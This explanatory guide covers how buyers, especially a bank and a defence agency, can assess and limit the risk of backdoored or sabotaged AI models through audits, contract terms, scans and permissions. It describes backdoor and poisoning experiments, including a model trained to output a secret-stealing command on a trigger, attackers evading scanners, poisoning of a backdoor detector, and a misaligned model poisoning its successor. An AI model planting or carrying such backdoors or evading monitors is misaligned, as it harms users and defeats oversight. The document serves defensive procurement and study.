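A security questionnaire is weaker evidence, since the vendor's own staff fill it in and often nobody checks the answers. It is still useful if the questions are precise and the contract makes a false answer a breach. For example, a buyer can ask how many people can change the fine-tuning data without anyone else's approval, rather than whether the vendor protects its training data, since the vendor can simply say yes to that.

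| Document | Who checks it | What it can show about training data | What it can show about weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An independent accountant | Whether controls on access worked, if the vendor included those systems | The same |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | Whether the vendor has a process for recording sources and checking quality | Whether the vendor has a process for testing and documenting its models |
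| Questionnaire | Often nobody | Whatever the vendor answers | Whatever the vendor answers |

None of these normally requires anyone to search the training examples for poison or scan the weights for a backdoor.

### Terms to ask for

A contract can deal with sabotage more directly. The table lists six terms in plain language, with a rough judgement of how likely a small customer is to get each one. A lawyer would have to adapt the wording.

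| Subject | Draft term | Prospects for a small customer |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | The vendor will name the base model, with its version and hash, and every company that supplied data for the vendor's own training. It will state what it doesn't know. | Good for the base model, poor for data suppliers |
| Control of training | Nobody at the vendor can change training data or finished weights without a second person's approval. The vendor will keep a log of all changes. | Fair, if the vendor already works this way |
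| Changes | The vendor will give 30 days' notice before changing the model, its hidden instructions or the system that directs requests, and will keep the old version available during that time. | Fair for new models, poor for hidden instructions |
| Incidents | The vendor will tell the customer within 72 hours if it has reason to think that someone tampered with the model, its data or a supplier's systems. | Fair, since many vendors already promise to report data breaches |
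| Testing | The customer may hire outsiders to test the model for hidden behaviour, and the vendor won't treat the tests as misuse. | Good for tests with prompts, poor for access to weights or data |
| Liability | The vendor will pay for losses that hidden behaviour in the model causes, whether or not anyone can prove who put it there. | Poor, beyond a low limit |

The incident term covers suspected incidents because proof could take months or never come. The liability term doesn't require proof of intent, because a customer that had to prove sabotage in court might never recover anything. CrowdStrike, for example, could show that DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code when prompts mentioned Tibet, but not that anyone had intended it.

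Even a good liability term may be worth little if the contract caps what the vendor owes. Suppose Larkfield pays $50,000 a year for its coding assistant, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, as many software contracts do. If the missing permission checks led to losses of $5 million, the vendor would pay at most $50,000, or 1 per cent of the losses.

The vendor also can't pass on promises it never received. If it built the assistant on open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, the weights came without any warranty, so the base model's developer would probably owe neither the vendor nor the bank anything. The bank can ask the vendor to accept that risk, but a small vendor may not have the money to pay a large claim.

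A vendor that has planted a backdoor will readily sign a promise that it hasn't, so the contract is useful mainly after someone discovers the backdoor. The terms on approval, logs and incidents are more useful when the vendor is honest and the saboteur is one of its employees or suppliers.

A small customer will often do better comparing vendors' standard terms than negotiating. It should concentrate on the name and hash of the base model, notice of changes, incident reports and permission to test, because an honest vendor can easily provide them. Regulation can also strengthen its position. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to include inspection and audit rights in contracts for technology services that support critical functions. A vendor that refuses these rights would lose that business from every bank the act covers, including small ones.

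### METR's access to Anthropic

Very few customers could send their own auditors into a large AI developer. Some independent evaluators now work inside these companies, and customers can read what they publish.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but outsiders could examine that information and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the six METR staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

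That power soon had a visible effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that the published evidence is incomplete.

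According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. But the data covered matters such as benchmarks, computing and staff numbers, so a buyer can't treat the report as evidence that Claude has no backdoor.

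Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, although the terms were stricter and let it block publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR and relied only on the risk report itself. Auditors with deeper access see more secrets, so the company has more reason to redact their reports. A customer may then get a better-founded conclusion but less evidence that it can check for itself.

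### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would work with the company under separate agreements.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the systems that keep them, or their successors, under control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the team will have access to selected models, checkpoints and relevant training data. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently.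 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team may say so.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can sample checkpoints and examine records of what the model did. Goodfire will study the inside of models to help monitor and debug their training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the review's staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

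Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't keep the promise. Many safety researchers agree that the programme falls well short of it, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

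### Are these auditors looking for backdoors?

None of the published scopes mentions backdoors that a person has planted. Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, but a model sabotaged by its developer would be doing what the developer intended. An insider's backdoor fits the question better, but a team examining whether training rewarded subversion has no particular reason to search for a few hundred code samples that mention a bank.

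The auditors might still find something by accident, especially Goodfire, which studies models during training. But they would face the same technical limits as anyone else who scans a large model for an unknown trigger.

Auditors' presence during development could be more valuable than their tools. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss problems that arise earlier, such as a misaligned model trying to poison its successor. The same applies to human saboteurs. If an employee deletes poisoned examples after training, an auditor who arrives later will find little, but one who was already there might see the data or the log of its deletion. Because AI models could also poison training data, rules about who can change it should cover AI agents as well as staff.

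Customers could press for an audit of whether any one person or AI agent could have changed the training data or weights without approval. An auditor with access to the permissions and logs could answer that with some confidence without having to find a backdoor, and the answer would probably reveal few commercial secrets.

### Grading the audits

These audits are hard to compare with one another. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in October that evaluation results were also hard to compare because methods were inconsistent, according to EconoTimes.

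In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest involves a time-limited audit, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. If auditors adopted such a scale, a customer could see how much an audit relied on the company's word.

That distinction is crucial for backdoors because an audit that relies on documents the vendor selects may catch poor controls but offers little protection from a dishonest vendor. A six-week pilot in which the vendor approves the staff and their access is far below the top of the scale. The buyer also needs to know what an audit covers, because even the most rigorous audit of biological risks would provide no evidence about sabotaged code.

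### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components).

The duty has several gaps from a buyer's point of view. It applies only to uses that the act classes as high-risk, such as deciding whether a person gets credit. Larkfield's loan-scoring system would normally count, but its coding assistant probably wouldn't. The words "unauthorised third parties" don't naturally describe a vendor that sabotages its own model. And the phrase "where appropriate" makes it debatable which measures a vendor needs.

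It also doesn't apply yet. High-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. They will start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponed duties include Article 25, which requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access they will provide. This could eventually give smaller firms a legal basis for demanding some of the terms in the table above.

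Since August 2025, the act has required developers of new general-purpose models to give companies that build products on those models documentation that covers the type and origin of the training data. The firm that makes Larkfield's assistant could ask for this documentation, and the bank could require the firm to pass on what it learns. But many open-weight models are exempt, and a general description of the data would not reveal 250 poisoned documents.

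### American rules

US federal agencies buy enough to influence vendors' terms. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It also advised them to specify when a vendor must give notice before adding new AI features. These rules deal mainly with data use and dependence on a single vendor.

In the defence authorisation act for 2026, signed in December 2025, Congress instructed the Pentagon to develop security requirements for its AI suppliers, covering risks such as data poisoning, tampering and malicious insiders. Private buyers could copy such requirements into their own contracts, as they already do with other government security standards.

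An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. They will help buyers worried about backdoors only if auditors examine who can alter training data and weights, and if buyers can learn the results. Because the law is aimed at large developers, it won't cover a small firm that fine-tunes their models or a volunteer who quantises them.

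The US government can also exclude a supplier altogether. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets it keep a product out of its systems if it judges the product to be a supply-chain risk. In 2026 the Pentagon used this power against Anthropic.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute began over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

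Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

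The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In a March court filing reported by *Wired*, an Anthropic executive replied that the company could not manipulate Claude once the military had it running. Any vendor that objects to a customer's work could train the next version of its model to refuse certain tasks or do them badly, and the customer might not notice.

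Both arguments have some force. A vendor can't alter a fixed copy that the Pentagon runs on isolated machines, but it could have planted a backdoor beforehand or could add one in an update. Every vendor has this power, so it is a reason to replace Anthropic with a competitor only if Anthropic is more likely to use it. The government could cite its serious disagreement with the company as evidence that it is. But Anthropic had stated its objections openly and lost business over them, while a company planning secret sabotage would have had good reason to accept the terms and keep quiet.

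Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that in August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position, not a response to a credible threat. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that the majority accepted the government's argument about the company's influence over its models.

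The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Pentagon relied on a different law in each case. According to 杨's Chinese news report *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫* ("Anthropic suffers a setback in its case against the Trump administration"), the law in the California case covers only adversaries who might sabotage or maliciously infiltrate government systems. The law in the Washington case defines risk more broadly and doesn't require a bad motive. The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had no bad motive.

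Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when there is no evidence of hostility, and that the Pentagon had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. A rule that requires no evidence of bad intent suits a buyer worried about hidden sabotage, since such evidence seldom exists. But it also lets a powerful customer call a vendor dangerous when the actual dispute is about contract terms.

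By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

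## How should a buyer act on incomplete evidence?

A buyer should treat a clean scan as weak evidence, combine checks that are likely to fail for different reasons, and limit the harm the model could do if every check missed a backdoor. How much to spend on each depends on what the model will be used for.

### What a scan result is worth

Suppose that 1 per cent of fine-tunes from suppliers contain a backdoor. The figure is invented, because nobody knows the real one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, but does not say how often. The scan's error rates come from Bulut's review of weight changes, which flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones.

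Out of 10,000 fine-tunes, 100 would contain a backdoor, and the scan would flag about 85 of them. It would also flag about 217 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 85 of the 302 flagged models, or 28 per cent, would therefore contain a backdoor. Of the 9,698 models that passed, 15 would contain one, or about 0.15 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the same results and works for any other figures. If p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate:

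P(backdoor | flagged) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

P(backdoor | passed) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A flag is a good reason to halt a purchase and investigate, but not to accuse the supplier. A pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 650.

That improvement disappears if an adaptive attacker cuts the detection rate to zero. The second formula then gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.978), or about 1.02 per cent, so the buyer has learned nothing from the clean scan. The figure is slightly above 1 per cent because the scan still wrongly flags a few clean models. An attacker might avoid detection by luck, for example with the one-character change to a web address that Bulut's reviewer always missed.

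| Assumed share of models with a backdoor | Probability after a flag | Probability after a pass | Probability after a pass, if the attacker always evades the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.015% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 28% | 0.15% | 1.02% |
| 10% | 81% | 1.7% | 10.2% |

A published false-positive rate may not apply to the buyer's models either. Before its correction for slower training, Khilar's detector flagged two of six clean models. If a scan wrongly flagged a third of clean models, a flagged model would have a 2.5 per cent chance of containing a backdoor instead of 28 per cent. A buyer can get a more relevant rate by running the scan on clean models it has fine-tuned itself.

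### Choosing a second check

Repeating the same check adds almost no new evidence. When Bulut had the language model review 31 pages a second time, it reached the same verdict on every one. A buyer who treated two clean reviews as independent would calculate a 0.02 per cent chance of a backdoor, but the actual chance would still be about 0.15 per cent.

A second check that uses a different method can add a lot of evidence. Bulut's other method, which ran the fine-tune and its base model on the same tasks, caught seven backdoored models that the weight review had missed. It missed one that the weight review had caught, so together they caught all 47 backdoored models. If their errors were independent, then after a flag from the weight review, a flag from the other method would raise the probability of a backdoor from 28 to about 98 per cent, and a pass would lower it to about 0.8 per cent.

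But the errors probably aren't independent, because both methods used the same language model as the reviewer, the same brief and the same six sample tasks. Both could miss a backdoor that affected only tasks very different from those six, or one that was already in the base model.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows how much the value of a second check can vary. The study tested 34 adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 30 of them poisoned. The adapters classified prompts as attacks or harmless requests, and a trigger made the poisoned ones call an attack harmless. One check added various phrases before the prompts and looked for changed answers. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, two versions of this check missed six poisoned adapters between them. A second check, which measured how unevenly training had changed the weights, caught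 all six.

The scores from the two checks still had a correlation of 0.74, probably because a stronger backdoor tends to raise both. With a 7-billion-parameter model, random differences between training runs changed the weights more than the poison did, so the weight check added nothing and a buyer using both checks would in effect have had only one. The study also included only four clean adapters of each size, too few to establish how often either check raises a false alarm.

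A buyer should ask what would make each check fail. Reading the training data, running the model and finding out who could change the weights have fairly different weaknesses. Each extra check also brings more false alarms that somebody has to investigate.

### Limiting the damage

The expected loss from a backdoor is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose the missing permission checks would cost Larkfield $5 million. At the invented 1 per cent rate, a fine-tune that passed the scan would carry an expected loss of about $7,700, or $51,000 if the attacker could always evade the scan. Measures that limited the damage to $500,000 would cut the expected loss by 90 per cent, whether or not the scan worked.

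An October 2026 experiment by the security company ProjectDiscovery shows where such measures can help. According to Caimito's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026), the company trained a Qwen model on 125 poisoned examples for less than $50. The model output a command to steal login keys and other secrets in all 50 tests with the trigger, and behaved normally in all 50 without it. But a model can't run a command itself. The software around it has to do that, and the computer has to allow the outgoing transfer. Blocking either step would stop the theft, even if nobody knew about the backdoor.

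The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires. The system should check that access at every request, and login credentials should expire when the job ends. Larkfield's coding agent might need to read one project and run its tests, but it doesn't need customer records or the password to the live system.

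The guidance also recommends human approval for actions where mistakes could do serious harm, such as connecting to an outside network or deleting important records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If staff have to approve dozens of harmless requests a day, they will probably stop reading them, so a short list of permitted destinations works better than constant requests for approval.

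Permissions can't stop the Larkfield payload, because the harm is in code that the bank asked for. Someone has to review that code, and automated tests can help. A test could log in as one customer and try to open another's account. A person should write the test, and the coding agent shouldn't be able to change it.

Automatic tools that check for backdoors also need protection from poisoning. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) tested Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors in changes to ordinary software by comparing them with examples of normal behaviour. Adding 100 backdoor-triggering inputs to those examples cut Lily's detection rate by almost half, to 54 per cent of individual changes and 46 per cent of full releases. A hardened version removed the poisoned inputs and restored the original rates.

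Logs should record which version of the model wrote each piece of code, so that if the bank later discovers a backdoor, it can find the code that needs checking. The agent shouldn't be able to alter the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' long chains of reasoning produce very large, repetitive logs, so somebody has to decide what to keep and what to read.

A gradual release starts with a few users and low-risk tasks, then adds more as results come in. The bank also needs a way to undo the release. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's AI standard, covers both kill switches and restoring the last known safe state. The bank should rehearse undoing the release, because an old model may no longer work with software that has changed since.

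A second supplier helps if the bank has to abandon the first. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's "fast-tracked migration" away from Anthropic, which was still under way in September, six months after the order to remove the company's products. A smaller organisation has fewer people to carry out a migration, though it also has less software to move.

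| Measure | Main costs | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Few permissions | Staff must set and update access, and the agent can do less alone | Misuse of access that the task really needs |
| Restricted network access | Staff must maintain a list of destinations, and some tools stop working | Flawed code that someone later runs elsewhere, or leaks through a permitted site |
| Review of generated code | Skilled staff time and slower releases | Flaws that look like reasonable design choices |
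| Logs | Storage, staff to read them and protection for the sensitive data in them | The first harmful act |
| Gradual release | A delay before most users benefit | A trigger that appears only after full release |
| Tested return to an earlier model | Upkeep of the old model and regular rehearsals | Harm already done, or a backdoor in both versions |
| Second supplier | Another contract, another set of checks and extra technical work | A backdoor in a base model that both suppliers use |

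None of these measures reliably stops subtly bad advice. A model that recommends a slightly weaker security design needs no special access, and its logs look normal. The best protection is to use the model for questions whose answers someone can check, and to have staff reach their own view on important decisions before they read the model's answer.

### Buying a hosted assistant for letters

Larkfield wants a hosted assistant to draft customer letters. The bank can't scan the model's weights, but the possible damage is modest if staff read and send every letter themselves.

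The bank chooses a reputable vendor that offers a pinned version and will give notice of changes. Before signing, it asks the assistant for 300 typical letters, including pairs whose prompts differ only in whether they name Larkfield or an invented bank. Checking the letters takes 15 hours at three minutes each. If the staff find no serious faults, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of similar letters contain a serious fault that its staff would notice. The bank repeats a few of the prompts every week to look for changes.

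The assistant gets no access to mailboxes or the customer database. Staff enter only the details that each letter needs, and the bank's own software adds legally required wording, such as complaint deadlines. One team uses the assistant for a month before anyone else, and the old letter templates stay available.

The bank should halt the purchase if the product works only with full access to the bank's mailboxes, or if the vendor won't give notice of changes. It should also halt the purchase if the product repeatedly writes worse letters for prompts that name Larkfield and the vendor can't explain why.

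The main remaining risk is to confidentiality, because the host receives everything that staff enter. The host could also change the model for this bank alone. A slight bias, such as discouraging some customers from complaining, might not be noticeable in any single letter, but the bank could look for it by comparing large batches of letters.

### Buying a fine-tuned coding model

Larkfield next pays a contractor to fine-tune a coding model, and can arrange better evidence before the work begins. The bank chooses the base model, downloads it from the developer and writes a precise brief. The contract requires the contractor to deliver the training data and settings along with the weights.

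When the model arrives, the bank checks the files for malicious code and compares the chat template with the original. Staff search the training data for the names of the bank, its customers and its systems, and read every match. They run the base model and the fine-tune on the bank's own tasks and compare the results. A language model can review the weight change in about 12 seconds, but the bank would also need clean fine-tunes for comparison. If those cost too much, the bank would probably do better to spend the money on repeating the contractor's training on the delivered data.

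If a check flags the model, the bank halts the purchase and investigates the finding. In most of Bulut's false alarms, an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", replaced part of a web address. An engineer can search the training data for examples that would teach the model to make this change.

The bank should cancel the purchase if the contractor withholds the data, if repeating the training gives a clearly different model, or if nobody can explain a change that affects security. It doesn't have to prove sabotage, because even a 28 per cent chance of a backdoor is far too high for software that protects customers' accounts.

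If the model passes, the buyer runs it on isolated machines that hold no live passwords and lets it download only approved software packages. The model works on internal tools first, and the code it writes goes through human review and the account test. The buyer keeps the previous model ready for use.

A flaw could remain if it looks harmless to everyone who reads the data and code and no test covers it. A backdoor in the base model could also survive.

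### Buying an open-weight model for defence

A defence agency wants an open-weight model to summarise intelligence reports on an isolated network. A hostile government might devote years to sabotaging such a model, so the agency should assume that the probability of sabotage is higher than 1 per cent and that the attacker has studied every published scanner. If it assumes a probability of 10 per cent and a detection rate of zero, the probability after a clean scan is 10.2 per cent. More scanning won't reduce that to an acceptable level, so the agency has to choose a use in which a sabotaged model could do little harm.

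The agency should still run the checks, which could catch a careless attacker or an impostor. It should download the model directly from a well-known developer, compare its hash with those of copies held by other organisations, and do any quantising itself. It should also read the template and run several scanners. A separate team should then test the model with secret prompts containing the agency's own code words, place names and future dates. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated team of this kind for critical systems and warn that no single safeguard is enough. The testing could take a long time. Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work only after months of security testing.

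The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Intelligence reports are sensitive, so the agency should give the model no tools and use it only to write summaries. Each summary should link to the original passages, and analysts should read these before making any serious decision. For the most important reports, a second model built on a different base model should write its own summary, and analysts should investigate any disagreement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests comparing models, but says this may cost too much for lower-risk uses. The second model can also take over if the agency has to withdraw the first.

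The agency should halt the purchase if the hash doesn't match, the model needs an outside connection, or one of the secret prompts causes a consistent change that nobody can explain. It should also halt the purchase if commanders plan to act on summaries without reading the sources, because the other safeguards don't protect against that.

The remaining risk is a backdoor triggered by a topic. For example, the model might leave out one important detail whenever a report concerns a particular country's forces. An analyst would notice the omission only by reading the original report, and might not have time to do that in a crisis. If the trigger were an event in the crisis, the backdoor might stay inactive throughout testing and gradual release, then affect every copy of the model at once.
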